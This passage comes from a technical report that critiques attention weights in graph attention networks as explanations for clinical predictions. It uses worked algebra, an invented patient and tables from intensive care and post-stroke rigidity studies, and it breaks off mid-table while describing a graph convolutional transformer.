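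Four of the six physicians wrote that the model could help with staffing and managing resources. That opinion is about the usefulness of predicting length of stay, and could apply equally to the boosting machine or the ordinary deep network. The ratings directly measure plausibility, and were negative for the population and barely positive for the patient. They could not measure faithfulness, because the physicians could not see what the network did. Guo and colleagues call the survey small and its insights preliminary, and recommend randomised field experiments to test whether such models improve care.

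## What the weights leave out: a calculation for one patient

Guo and colleagues present edge attention, node attention and their product as measures of importance, but do not relate these numbers to the model's output. A few lines of algebra can do this for a simplified version of their network.

The simplified network has one attention head and no nonlinear function after the weighted sum. In place of the final feed-forward network it has a linear readout, a vector $u$ whose dot product with the patient's summary vector gives the log-odds $z$ of the outcome. Its three steps are

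$$h_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ji} W h_j, \qquad h_G = \sum_i \beta_i h_i', \qquad z = u \cdot h_G .$$

Substituting each step into the next gives

$$z = \sum_i \sum_j \beta_i\,\alpha_{ji}\,(u \cdot W h_j).$$

The output is therefore a sum with one term per edge, and each term has three factors. The product of the first two, $\beta_i\alpha_{ji}$, is the interaction score. The third, $u \cdot W h_j$, which this report calls the content term, is the value of the source variable's message on the log-odds scale. The interaction score omits the content term, which can vary in size and sign, so the score does not show how much an edge changes the prediction or in which direction.

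### Three edges into one node

An invented patient has three variables (age, a respiratory diagnosis and heart rate), and a model predicts whether the patient's stay will exceed a week. The respiratory node has a node attention of 0.7. Half of its incoming information comes from age, a quarter from itself and a quarter from heart rate.

| Edge into the respiratory node | Edge attention | Interaction score | Content term | Contribution to the log-odds | Change in the log-odds if one cuts the edge |
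|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From age | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.1 | 0.035 | +0.14 |
| From itself | 0.25 | 0.175 | 2.0 | 0.350 | −0.40 |
| From heart rate | 0.25 | 0.175 | −1.0 | −0.175 | +0.30 |

The edge from age has the highest interaction score but the smallest contribution, a tenth of what the diagnosis contributes through its edge to itself. The two edges that don't come from age have equal scores, but one raises the prediction and the other lowers it. In a diagram where thicker lines mean higher scores, a clinician would see one thick line from age and two identical thinner ones.

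The last column assumes that the remaining shares grow in proportion until they sum to 1, and that the node attention stays at 0.7. Cutting the edge from age then raises the log-odds by 0.14, even though the edge was contributing a small positive amount. A variable with a large share and a weak message takes weight away from stronger messages. Here, cutting the edge passes age's half of the mixture to the other two messages, whose average content is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for age.

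Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived an exact formula for the effect of small changes in a text classifier with one attention layer and a linear readout. Each head of their classifier has one set of attention weights over the words. If word $t$ has weight $\alpha_t$, content $c_t$ and a score $s_t$ before the softmax, the output of one head is $f = \sum_t \alpha_t c_t$, and their result amounts to

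$$df = \alpha_t\,\big[\,dc_t + (c_t - f)\,ds_t\,\big].$$

Changing a word alters both its content and its weight. The change in weight matters only to the extent that the word's content differs from the weighted average $f$. Since $\alpha_t$ multiplies both parts, attention affects how sensitive the output is to a word. Lopardo and colleagues note that this can explain some of the correlation between attention weights and gradient-based explanations. But the bracketed term can have any size and either sign, and attention weights contain no information about it.

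The contributions in the table also depend on an arbitrary reference point. All the interaction scores in the graph sum to 1, so adding 1 to every content term and subtracting 1 from the model's constant would leave every prediction unchanged. The three contributions would then be 0.385, 0.525 and 0, and heart rate would seem to have no effect. Clinicians need a stated reference point, such as an average patient, to interpret a contribution. This shift does not change the effects of cutting an edge.

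### Size and sign in trained models

The example would matter little if all the messages in a trained network had similar sizes and the same sign. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the lengths of the transformed vectors in BERT, an early language model, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22 percent around their average. In the most variable head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

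BERT puts a great deal of attention on separator marks, commas and full stops, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that their transformed vectors were short, so the marks added little to the output. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69. Some researchers had thought these marks were important because of their large weights. BERT also reduced the influence of common words by shortening their vectors, although its attention weights were almost unrelated to how common a word was.

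A vector with a low weight can also add more to the sum than one with a high weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which adds twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. In the language model GPT-2, some vectors with low attention had much greater lengths.

A vector's length still doesn't determine its effect on the prediction. A long vector at right angles to $u$ has a content term of zero, and one that points away from $u$ lowers the log-odds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested how often the input with the most attention is evidence against the prediction. They removed that input from each example and checked whether the model became more confident in its prediction. It did in 31 percent of cases for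 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, 28 percent for news topics and 40 percent for questions about images.

Liu and colleagues then multiplied each weight by its gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with the weight. This removed most of the errors, and the failure rates fell to 2, 3 and 6 percent. The decomposition may explain the improvement. In the simplified network, the gradient of $z$ with respect to $\alpha_{ji}$ is $\beta_i (u \cdot W h_j)$, so multiplying it by the weight gives exactly the edge's contribution. In the more complicated models that Liu and colleagues tested, the gradient only approximates the missing factor locally.

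These experiments used text and images, so we can't assume the percentages hold for hospital tables. The reason for the errors also applies there, though, because attention weights are never negative in any of these models.

### Node attention belongs to a mixture

Grouping the same sum by source variable gives

$$z = \sum_j t_j\,(u \cdot W h_j), \qquad t_j = \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_{ji}.$$

Here $t_j$ is the share of the patient's summary that variable $j$ supplies through all of its outgoing edges, including the one to itself. It can differ greatly from the node attention $\beta_j$.

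Suppose the invented patient's remaining nodes, age and heart rate, each have a node attention of 0.15, and each take 40 percent of their information from age, 30 percent from the diagnosis and 30 percent from heart rate.

| Variable | Node attention | Share of the summary supplied | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.047 |
| Respiratory diagnosis | 0.70 | 0.265 | 0.530 |
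| Heart rate | 0.15 | 0.265 | −0.265 |

The contributions sum to 0.312, which corresponds to a probability of about 58 percent. The respiratory node receives 70 percent of the node attention, but the diagnosis supplies little more than a quarter of the summary. Age supplies almost half of the summary but hardly affects the prediction. A chart of node attention would have the right variable at the top, but only because the diagnosis happens to have a large content term, which makes its contribution the largest. If that term were 0.2 instead of 2.0, heart rate would have the largest effect, yet the chart could look the same.

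The published figures for the 46-year-old man in the intensive care study show the same kind of gap. The three largest edges into his respiratory diagnosis, from age and two medication mixtures, accounted for 51.54 of its 71.81 points of node attention. Other variables therefore supplied at least 72 percent of the mixture at the node labelled "respiratory diagnosis", and the diagnosis's own message supplied at most 28 percent, although that message may also have reached the summary through other nodes. A physician who reads the large circle as the importance of the diagnosis credits one variable with information that came mostly from others.

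### A product of weights is not an interaction

For two yes-or-no variables, the statistical interaction on the log-odds scale is

$$z(1,1) - z(1,0) - z(0,1) + z(0,0),$$

where the numbers in brackets indicate whether each condition is present. It measures how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate effects. To compute it, one needs the model's output for four versions of a patient. The interaction score uses one version and does not use the output at all.

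The interaction scores can be positive even when every statistical interaction is zero. This would happen if the attention weights were the same for every patient. In the simplified network, each content term depends on a single variable, so $z$ would then be a sum of separate effects.

In a trained network, the weights vary between patients, so interactions can arise when the value of one variable changes the weight on another variable's message. The size of these interactions depends on how much the weights change and on the messages they multiply, so a large weight that barely changes from patient to patient produces almost no interaction.

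It is also possible to have a strong interaction with a score of zero. Suppose two diagnoses each have a node that takes information only from itself, and the pooling step weights the two nodes equally. The summary then contains $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, where each $x$ is 1 if the diagnosis is present and 0 if it is absent. Let the final network compute

$$\max(0,\ 2h_G - 1).$$

The result is 1 if the patient has both diagnoses and 0 otherwise, so the two variables clearly interact. Yet no edge passes information between them, so their interaction score is zero in both directions. The model of Guo and colleagues also has a feed-forward network after the pooling step, which can combine variables in the same way without the attention weights showing it.

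### When all the messages are the same

The weights have no effect at all if every message entering a node is the same vector $v$. The shares sum to 1, so

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\,v = v$$

whatever the individual shares are. One could move all the attention from age to heart rate and get the same prediction.

Trained networks can come close to this. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) describes text models whose LSTMs generated vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, so that very different sets of attention weights produced almost the same average. Randomly shuffling the weights changed these models' output little.

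*GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), which is unrelated to the method of the same name for missing clinical data, describes a chest X-ray classifier whose final stage is a graph attention network. Each node is a radiological finding, and edges link findings that tend to occur together. In a standard layer, each node would add up its neighbours' transformed vectors, weighted by attention. In the evaluated version, each node instead adds up weighted copies of its own transformed vector. Because the weights sum to 1, the result is always that same vector. With the trained parameters fixed, neither the attention weights nor the graph affects the output, as long as every node keeps an incoming edge.

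Khanbayov and colleagues report that when they replaced their model's graph with one that had 12 extra edges and lacked two of the original ones, the classification score on 4,500 test images stayed at exactly 0.6002. Yet their graph stage had beaten a linear one by 13.8 percentage points on a set of tuberculosis X-rays. On one run, an ordinary neural network of similar size closed about 69 percent of that gap. The group attributes the rest to other differences between the two networks, since the graph could not have caused it. A graph attention model's accuracy is therefore not evidence that its attention matters. Anyone could have extracted this model's attention weights and drawn them as a graph of related findings, but the drawing would not have shown that the weights did not contribute to its performance.

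### What a full-sized model adds

Real models have parts that the simplified network lacks, and most of them make the weights harder to interpret.

If a nonlinear function follows the weighted sum, the output can no longer be divided among the edges. For example, the function might replace negative numbers with zero. If each message is a single number, and the messages are 0.1, 2.0 and −3.0 with the same shares as before, the respiratory node's sum is −0.2 and its output is zero. The edge attention is still the same as in the first table. A nonlinear classifier after the pooling step has a similar effect. It has no single vector $u$ for all patients, so the same message can raise the prediction for one patient and lower it for another. Liu and colleagues found that attention pointed in the wrong direction more often as they added nonlinear layers to their text models.

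Many transformers also have residual connections, which add a node's old vector to its new one. The node's own information then arrives by two routes, and edge attention covers only one. If the diagnosis node kept its full vector in addition to a quarter-share of the attention, a reader of the weights would greatly underestimate how much of the diagnosis remained in it. Lopardo and colleagues point out that this addition is linear, so the algebra can include it, but the extra term has no attention weight and would not appear in a picture of the edges.

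Averaging several heads loses more information, because each head has its own matrix $W$ and therefore its own content terms. Suppose age has a content of +1 in one head and −1 in another. If the first head gives age all of its attention and the second gives it none, the average contribution is +0.5. If the weights are swapped, it is −0.5. The averaged attention is 0.5 in both cases, so age could have opposite effects in two patients with the same averaged weights. Taking the highest weight across the heads would not help, since it is 1 in both cases.

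Lopardo and colleagues compared attention with other explanation methods on a film review. Whether they averaged the attention heads or took the maximum, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, unlike every other method they tried. All the methods ranked "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input showed that its effect was negative. LIME removes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output.

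### The same favourites at every node

The edges are also limited in models that use the original GAT score, because its attention is static: each head ranks the sources in the same order at every destination. Brody and colleagues call attention dynamic if, whichever source is chosen for each destination, some setting of the model's parameters ranks every chosen source first at its destination. They prove that GATv2 can compute dynamic attention and that a GAT head cannot.

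The destination can still affect the size of the shares, within limits that one can work out. Write the GAT score as

$$e_{ji} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(r_i + s_j),$$

where $r_i = a_1^\top W h_i$ depends only on the destination and $s_j = a_2^\top W h_j$ only on the source.

LeakyReLU has a slope of 1 for positive numbers and 0.2 for negative ones, so for two sources $j$ and $k$ with $s_j > s_k$,

$$R^{0.2} \le \frac{\alpha_{ji}}{\alpha_{ki}} \le R, \qquad R = \exp(s_j - s_k).$$

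If $R$ is 9, age can get nine times as much attention as heart rate at one node and 1.55 times as much at another, but heart rate can never get as much as age. The content term of an edge depends only on its source. So within one head of the simplified network, the edges from age to the lungs and from age to the heart carry the same message and have the same rank among the edges entering their destinations. Only the sharpness of the attention and the weight of the destination node can differ between the two edges.

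With several heads, the averaged ranking can vary between destinations even when each head's own ranking stays the same. Suppose the only two sources are age and a medication, and that one head gives age more weight while another gives the medication more, each with an $R$ of 9. At a destination where the first head is sharp and the second is flat, age gets 90 percent of the weight from the first and 39 percent from the second, an average of 65 percent. At a destination where the first is flat and the second is sharp, age gets 61 and 10 percent, an average of 35 percent, so the medication ranks first there.

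This helps interpret the list of leading interactions from the intensive care study. At the respiratory diagnosis, age has the highest average score, 0.0285, and the nutritional and anti-inflammatory agents are not in the top ten. At heart rate, these agents score 0.0301 and age scores only 0.0131. A single GAT head could not produce both orders for the same patient, but several heads together could, as could averaging over patients with different rankings.

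The ten leading edges start from only four variables, which is consistent with static attention but does not prove it. A model with dynamic attention could produce the same list if those four variables were useful everywhere. Separate weights for each head would help to distinguish the two, but the published explanations give one score per edge, both for the 46-year-old man and for the averages over patients.

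Static attention need not make predictions worse. Brody and colleagues advise that GAT is sufficient when a problem has one overall ranking of influential nodes, and that GATv2 is better when the most influential neighbours differ from node to node. Age and a respiratory diagnosis may well matter for nearly every patient in intensive care, so a static model could predict well while its edges revealed almost nothing about particular pairs. Switching to GATv2 removes the limit on rankings, but its attention weights still omit the content of the messages.

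### What the weights state correctly

The weights do give the exact proportions in which the network mixed its vectors. In the invented patient, half of the mixture at the respiratory node came from age, regardless of how the readout then used that mixture. Guo and colleagues first define the interaction score in nearly this way, as the proportion of a node's importance that comes from the flow of information from another node.

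Such proportions can show that a node has kept little of its own information, as with the 46-year-old man's diagnosis, so a clinician can see that the node's label is misleading. But even a variable that supplied almost nothing to any node could change the prediction, because its value enters $r_i$, which sets how sharply its own node distributes attention among the others, so the proportions cannot rule a variable out. Some later models also report the content term that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lack.

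## Two graph models of the same stroke patients

Xu and colleagues applied the framework of Guo and colleagues to stroke records with two networks, GATv2 and Graphormer. They wanted to know what predicts stiffness after a stroke, but their tables also show how much an attention-based explanation changes when the network changes. This matters because a clinician might expect two models that learn from the same patients and predict about equally well to give the same reasons.

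### The patients and the five models

The data cover 519,000 hospital stays of adults with stroke between 2016 and 2020, drawn from US hospital records in the Healthcare Cost and Utilization Project. The outcome is post-stroke rigidity, which is stiffness and increased muscle tone that limits movement and hampers rehabilitation. Physicians on the team picked 55 diagnosis codes that indicate rigidity, and 43 percent of the stays had at least one. The models therefore predict whether a hospital recorded rigidity, which depends on coding habits as well as on whether the patient had it.

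The team removed the 55 rigidity codes from the predictors but kept a yes-or-no flag for nervous system diseases, the code group that contains most of them. If the flag had still counted those codes, it would have nearly revealed the outcome. The models' modest accuracy suggests that the flag did not count them.

Xu and colleagues added variables in four steps, following the order in which a hospital learns them, and trained five models at each step. The AUROCs were:

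| Variables available | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Transformer | Graphormer | GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission details and existing conditions (27 variables) | 0.566 | 0.555 | 0.567 | 0.560 | 0.555 |
| Plus assessments and treatments in hospital (34) | 0.692 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.719 |
| Plus groups of diagnoses and procedures (73) | 0.704 | 0.725 | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.736 |
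| Plus discharge details (79) | 0.724 | 0.738 | 0.746 | 0.743 | 0.752 |

With admission data alone, no model does much better than guessing. Adding the seven variables from the second step, which include the NIH Stroke Scale and four-level grades for severity and mortality risk, improves performance by 0.126 to 0.164. Discharge details come after the rigidity diagnosis, so the team based its explanations on the 73-variable models, which exclude them.

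The models' AUROCs differ by at most 0.032 at every step. With 73 variables, GATv2 leads the transformer by 0.005, and Graphormer trails it by 0.004. Given 1,000 random pairs of one patient with rigidity and one without, GATv2 would rank about 736 correctly and Graphormer about 727. The paper's results section describes performance as similar and argues that explainability should therefore decide between the models. This is more accurate than the abstract, which reports that graph-based methods outperform the others, with an AUROC of 0.75. That figure is GATv2's with the discharge details included, and Graphormer does not beat the transformer at any step.

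XGBoost may also have been undertrained. It ran for 100 rounds at a learning rate of 0.001, which shrinks each tree's correction to a thousandth of its size. After 100 such rounds, an ensemble has moved only about a tenth of the way towards fitting its training data. It can still rank patients reasonably well, but other settings might have closed the gap.

### The variables with the most node attention

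Averaged over patients, the two graph models give the most node attention to these variables:

| Rank | Graphormer | GATv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mortality-risk grade | Mortality-risk grade |
| 2 | Severity grade | Calendar year |
| 3 | NIH Stroke Scale | Stroke score on record (yes or no) |
| 4 | Symptoms and signs | Infectious and parasitic diseases |
| 5 | Payment source | Injuries and poisonings |
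| 6 | Nervous system diseases | Eye diseases |
| 7 | Urban or rural home | Region of the hospital |
| 8 | Region of the hospital | Genitourinary diseases |
| 9 | Genitourinary diseases | Medical and surgical procedures |
| 10 | Diabetes | Age |

The two lists share three entries: the mortality-risk grade, the region and genitourinary diseases. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 73 variables would share 1.4 entries on average, and would share three or more about one time in eight. The lists also agree on first place, which is less likely to be chance.

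Xu and colleagues nevertheless find that the models agree on the main predictors, which they identify as the two grades and the NIH Stroke Scale. This agreement requires comparing Graphormer's node attention with GATv2's average outward edge attention, the average share that a variable supplies to all the nodes. The severity grade and the stroke score rank first and third on GATv2's outward list, but neither is in its top ten for node attention. Graphormer's outward list contains none of the three main predictors and begins with elective admission and eye diseases.

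There is a good argument for counting the outward list, because a variable can reach the patient's summary through other nodes. Six of GATv2's ten leading edges start from the severity grade, and their interaction scores add up to 0.134. If the network has a single attention layer, like the model of Guo and colleagues, the severity grade supplies at least 13.4 percent of the average summary through those edges alone, while its own node attention is at most 3.3 percent. So GATv2 passes on a good deal of severity information that a chart of its node attention would not show.

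The lists for the other three models, logistic regression, XGBoost and a transformer, overlap much more. They are based on SHAP values, and any two share eight or nine of their ten variables. All three include clot-dissolving treatment and thrombectomy (surgical removal of the clot), which appear in none of the graph models' lists. Because the three models are very different, the greater overlap may come from using the same measure, SHAP. Graphormer on a fully connected graph is nearly an ordinary transformer, yet its node-attention list shares only five variables with the transformer's SHAP list.

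Xu and colleagues did not compute SHAP values for the two graph models, GATv2 and Graphormer. Similar SHAP lists would mean that the models depend on similar variables and that their node attention differs only because each network routes information differently. If the lists differed, the models would probably be using the data differently. The team compared XGBoost's built-in importance scores with its SHAP values and found a rank correlation of 0.81, but did not check node attention this way.

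### The edges

For pairs of variables, the lists overlap less. These are the five leading edges from each model:

| Rank | Graphormer | Score | GATv2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urban or rural home → mortality risk | 0.0051 | Severity → mortality risk | 0.0629 |
| 2 | Elective admission → mortality risk | 0.0049 | Symptoms and signs → mortality risk | 0.0242 |
| 3 | Symptoms and signs → mortality risk | 0.0048 | Severity → calendar year | 0.0188 |
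| 4 | Eye diseases → NIH Stroke Scale | 0.0047 | Digestive diseases → mortality risk | 0.0170 |
| 5 | Eye diseases → symptoms and signs | 0.0047 | Severity → stroke score on record | 0.0148 |

The edge from symptoms and signs to mortality risk is the only one in the top ten of both Graphormer and GATv2. One match among 5,329 possible edges is less impressive than it looks, because both models give the mortality-risk node the most attention, which lifts every edge that enters it. Four of Graphormer's top ten edges and three of GATv2's end there. If each model had picked the starting nodes of those edges at random from the 73 variables, at least one would match about 16 percent of the time.

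The paper labels the scores "edge attention", but they appear to be interaction scores, because none is close to 0.26, the average outward attention of GATv2's severity grade. Dividing them by the destination's node attention, as with the intensive care edges, suggests that the severity grade supplies about 43 percent of the attention at GATv2's mortality-risk node. Graphormer's leading edge supplies only 2.7 percent at the same node, where equal shares would be 1.4 percent each. Graphormer's ten leading scores range from 0.0051 to 0.0043, so a tiny change in the weights could reorder them or bring in other edges.

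Xu and colleagues single out Graphormer's edge from elective admission to mortality risk as reasonable, since an unscheduled admission suggests a more serious case. By the same division, elective admission supplies about 2.6 percent at the mortality-risk node, compared with an average of 15 percent over all nodes. If both tables use the same weights, the model gives elective admission less weight at that node than it does on average. The edge ranks second because the mortality-risk node has so much node attention.

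GATv2's list has another weakness. Unlike the original GAT, GATv2 allows each destination to rank the sources differently, but the severity grade still supplies between 22 and 43 percent of the attention at all six destinations where it appears in the top ten, including calendar year and injuries. A network that can vary its rankings may still learn to weight one source heavily at nearly every destination, and most of that source's edges then provide little information about particular pairs.

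The team also mentions a GATv2 link between the stroke score and the severity grade, "which makes sense", but no such edge is in the model's top ten. They suggest that the networks differ because rigidity may arise through several pathways, or because the data may contain too few clinical assessments for the dominant interactions to emerge. Both explanations treat the edges as findings about patients, but the near-ties in Graphormer's list and the variable that recurs in GATv2's could produce much of the mismatch regardless of how the variables interact in patients.

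### Why equally accurate models give different explanations

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) reports that this happens on a wide variety of datasets. It happens easily when variables can substitute for one another.

Suppose a hospital grades severity and mortality risk from 1 to 4 and almost always gives a patient the same grade on both. A severity model computes the log-odds of rigidity as the severity grade minus 2, and a mortality model computes them as the mortality-risk grade minus 2. For a patient with a 3 on both, each model predicts a 73 percent chance of rigidity. A faithful explanation of either model would include only the grade that model uses. Lowering only the severity grade to 2 confirms this, because the severity model's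 prediction falls to 50 percent and the mortality model's stays at 73 percent.

Many variables in real stroke records can partly substitute for one another, and calendar year may be one of them. In *Trends and disparities in NIHSS reporting and outcomes in acute ischemic stroke*, Malhotra, Kiss and colleagues (2026) used a database from the same US project to study when hospitals record the NIH Stroke Scale. The share of stays with a recorded score rose from 14 percent in December 2016 to more than half in June 2019. It also varied by region and was higher among patients who received clot-dissolving drugs or thrombectomy. The billing codes for the score begin with R29.7, which is within the range that Xu and colleagues use for symptoms and signs. Unless Xu and colleagues removed these codes, every patient with a coded score also has the symptoms flag. Year, region, treatment, the symptoms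 flag and the flag for a recorded score therefore overlap, so one network may use the year for information that another takes from the flags.

This explanation for why calendar year ranks second in GATv2 is a guess, since the team does not discuss it. The label "year" may also mislead, because the two grades together supply about 39 percent of the mixture at the calendar-year node, so some of the attention on "year" goes to information about how ill the patient was. Shuffling the years between patients and measuring the loss of accuracy would show how much the model depends on them. The team ran this kind of test on its transformer but not on the graph models.

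*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often accurate models disagree in this way. It compared SHAP values on 24 datasets, using only cases for which the models predicted the same class, and counted two explanations as substantially different if their rank correlation was below 0.5. Among four tree-based models and a logistic regression, 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons met that criterion. In a further experiment, the rate was 10 percent between tree-based models but 34.4 percent between neural networks. Thackshanaramana attributes the higher rate to the networks' random starting weights and the order of the training data. In one example, two models rated defendants as likely to reoffend, but one relied mainly on prior convictions and the other on age. "Neither is wrong," Thackshanaramana writes of the two explanations. However, the models had to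 agree only on the class, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in their predicted probabilities.

Starting weights appear to matter in particular. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared networks that gave the same prediction but had different sources of randomness in their training. Networks with different starting weights tended to share fewer of their most relevant features than networks that differed only in the order of the data. Neither study looked at node attention, but a useful control for the stroke models would be to train GATv2 several times and compare the resulting lists. Xu and colleagues report one list per network, and the lists from two runs of GATv2 might differ as much as those from GATv2 and Graphormer do.

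Attention weights can also differ between two models that behave identically. One network could keep the severity grade's information at its own node and give that node all the attention. Another could copy the information into the calendar-year node and pool only from there. Both could give the same output for every patient, yet a chart of node attention would show severity at 100 percent for the first and year at 100 percent for the second. Both charts would report the pooling correctly, but a clinician who read the second as showing which variable drives the prediction would wrongly conclude that it was the year. SHAP values do not have this problem, because they depend only on how the output changes with the inputs.

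So a mismatch between two explanations does not prove that either is unfaithful to its own model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) treats such conflicts as a reason to ask whether explanations reflect a model's predictive behaviour. Answering that requires testing each model separately. Some disagreement is even desirable. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that explanations should show the differences between competing models, but should match when the models make decisions the same way. The tables for GATv2 and Graphormer do not show which of these cases applies.

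The mismatch is a bigger problem for anyone who reads the edges as facts about stroke. Doctors at a hospital that used Graphormer would see edges involving elective admission and eye diseases, while doctors at one that used GATv2 would see edges involving the severity grade and calendar year, even though the two models are almost equally accurate. Such edges are at most hypotheses to check in the data by other means.

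### One patient and one specialist

Xu and colleagues also show GATv2's graph for a man with a moderate to severe stroke. He scored 19 on the NIH Stroke Scale, had a thrombectomy, and received the second-lowest grade for both severity and mortality risk. The model estimated his probability of rigidity at 87.4 percent, and he did have rigidity.

His full graph has 5,329 edges, and the picture shows the 11 with the highest interaction scores. The mortality-risk node has 14.841 percent of the node attention, and the NIH Stroke Scale node has 10.259 percent. The edge from thrombectomy to the NIH Stroke Scale has an interaction score of 2.568 percent, about 137 times the average for an edge. Dividing 2.568 by 10.259 gives 25 percent, the share of the NIH Stroke Scale node's information that came from thrombectomy.

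The picture shows the thrombectomy, which the averages hide. Only 4 percent of the patients had one, so even if the treatment gets a large share in each of their graphs, it can disappear from a list averaged over everyone. The team describes the node percentages as contributions to the final prediction, but the picture doesn't even show whether the thrombectomy raised or lowered the man's 87.4 percent.

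The team asked one stroke specialist for feedback, who found it clinically meaningful that thrombectomy and age fed into the stroke score and the mortality-risk grade, because age is a known risk factor and thrombectomy may affect recovery through vascular or inflammatory pathways. The thrombectomy edge has a simpler explanation. Malhotra and colleagues found a median stroke score of 15 or 16 among patients who had a thrombectomy and 3 among those who had neither that nor clot-dissolving drugs. Thrombectomy is a sign of a severe stroke, so a network could use it to refine or replace the score without learning anything about recovery.

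A link between eye diseases and the stroke score would be just as easy to justify, since the scale includes a test for vision loss. The specialist did not compare the edges with GATv2's weaker ones or with Graphormer's, so the feedback is weak evidence that the edges are plausible and no evidence that they are faithful to the model. Xu and colleagues ask for broader expert evaluation and warn that their results are closer to correlations and "may include randomness". They cite a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace on the unsettled debate over attention as explanation, but they still call the framework intrinsically interpretable and do not test whether its weights track the predictions.

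### A later study of the same outcome

In *Understanding Structured Health Data through Interaction-Aware Mixture-of-Experts*, Park, Ding and Guo (2026) studied post-stroke rigidity using a smaller set of 129,401 admissions from the same years. Ding and Guo had also worked on the earlier study. Averaged over 30 training runs, XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.763 and GATv2 0.751, the reverse of their earlier order. Three other neural networks for tables scored between 0.762 and 0.764. The figures cannot be compared directly with those of the earlier study because the patients and variables differ, but GATv2's small lead there was evidently not a general advantage on this task.

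Park and colleagues kept GATv2 as one way of encoding a record, but took their explanations from the weights their model gives to several small networks, called experts. Some experts each receive one version or part of the record, one is meant to capture information that the parts share, and one is meant to capture information that appears only when the parts are combined. Another network sets the experts' weights for each patient.

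These weights also changed with the design. The experts for shared and combined information received substantial weight when the inputs were the outputs of three different table models, or groups within the record such as diagnoses and procedures. When the inputs were a graph, a table and a text version of the same record, more weight went to the experts for single versions. Yet training the model without the shared and combined experts changed the AUROC by no more than 0.0001 in any of the three designs. The full model may still have used those experts, since the remaining ones could learn to make up for their absence. Even so, the result shows that a large weight on an "interaction" expert is poor evidence that the task needs interactions.

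The researchers also checked ten patients and found that other patients with similar internal representations received similar weights. This is a weak test because the network computes the weights from those representations. Park and colleagues interpret the weights more cautiously than the earlier study did, treating them as patterns in how the model allocates its prediction, "rather than direct clinical evidence of synergy or redundancy".

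## Graph transformers for diagnosis codes and bedside measurements

Guo et al. and Xu et al. let every variable send information to every other and learn the weights during training. Other researchers first build statistical or medical knowledge into the graph. This can steer a model towards sensible links, but any picture of the edges then partly shows what the researchers built in.

### Which diagnosis led to which treatment

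Hospital records often omit the reasons doctors order treatments. A record may list a cough, abdominal pain and the cough medicine benzonatate without linking the medicine to the cough. In *Learning the Graphical Structure of Electronic Health Records with Graph Convolutional Transformer*, Choi, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to get a model to learn such links while training it on an ordinary prediction task.

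The model represents each hospital visit as a feature graph, with a node for each diagnosis, treatment or laboratory result code on the record. An extra node represents the whole visit, and the model uses this node's final vector to make predictions about the visit. The model has three layers with one attention head each.

A mask, $M$, rules out links that the researchers consider impossible. Its entries are 0 for permitted links and $-\infty$ for forbidden ones, so the softmax gives forbidden links an attention weight of exactly zero. For instance, treatments can exchange information with diagnoses and laboratory results, but not with other treatments.

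A second matrix, $P$, contains conditional probabilities from the training records, such as how often patients with chest pain have an electrocardiogram. Choi and colleagues give a preset value to links that must exist, such as those between the visit and its diagnoses, and scale each row to sum to 1. The first layer uses $P$ in place of learned attention, because in early trials an ordinary transformer often spread its first-layer attention evenly over all the codes. Later layers calculate their own attention. If the rows of $C^{(j)}$ are the nodes' vectors after layer $j$, then

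$$C^{(1)} = \mathrm{MLP}\big(P\,C^{(0)}W_V\big), \qquad C^{(j)} = \mathrm{MLP}\big(\hat A^{(j)}C^{(j-1)}W_V\big) \ \text{ for } j>1,$$

$$\hat A^{(j)} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d} + M\Big).$$

MLP stands for a small feed-forward network, and each layer has its own learned matrices.

A penalty discourages the later layers from straying far from the earlier ones. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

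$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ. Moving from shares of 80 and 20 percent to an even split costs 0.19, and reversing them costs 0.83. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\Big[D_{KL}\big(P\,\|\,\hat A^{(1)}\big) + \sum_{j>1} D_{KL}\big(\hat A^{(j-1)}\,\|\,\hat A^{(j)}\big)\Big],$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ measures the prediction errors and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. By these equations, the first layer still calculates a map $\hat A^{(1)}$, but only the penalty uses it.

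### Predictions with true, likely and random links

No public hospital data include the true links between diagnoses, treatments and laboratory results, so Choi and colleagues generated 50,000 artificial visits. Their program drew the diagnoses first, then treatments for each diagnosis, then laboratory results for each treatment. They also used 41,026 real intensive care stays of less than 24 hours from eICU, a US database.

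They compared their model with several others, including networks that used fixed links instead of attention. The table gives AUROC for the eICU tasks and AUPRC for finding links. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is more sensitive than AUROC to errors on rare positives.

| Model | Finding links, artificial data (AUPRC) | Naming a hidden diagnosis, artificial data (accuracy) | Readmission, eICU (AUROC) | Death, eICU (AUROC) |
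|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed true links | 1.000 | 28.3% | – | – |
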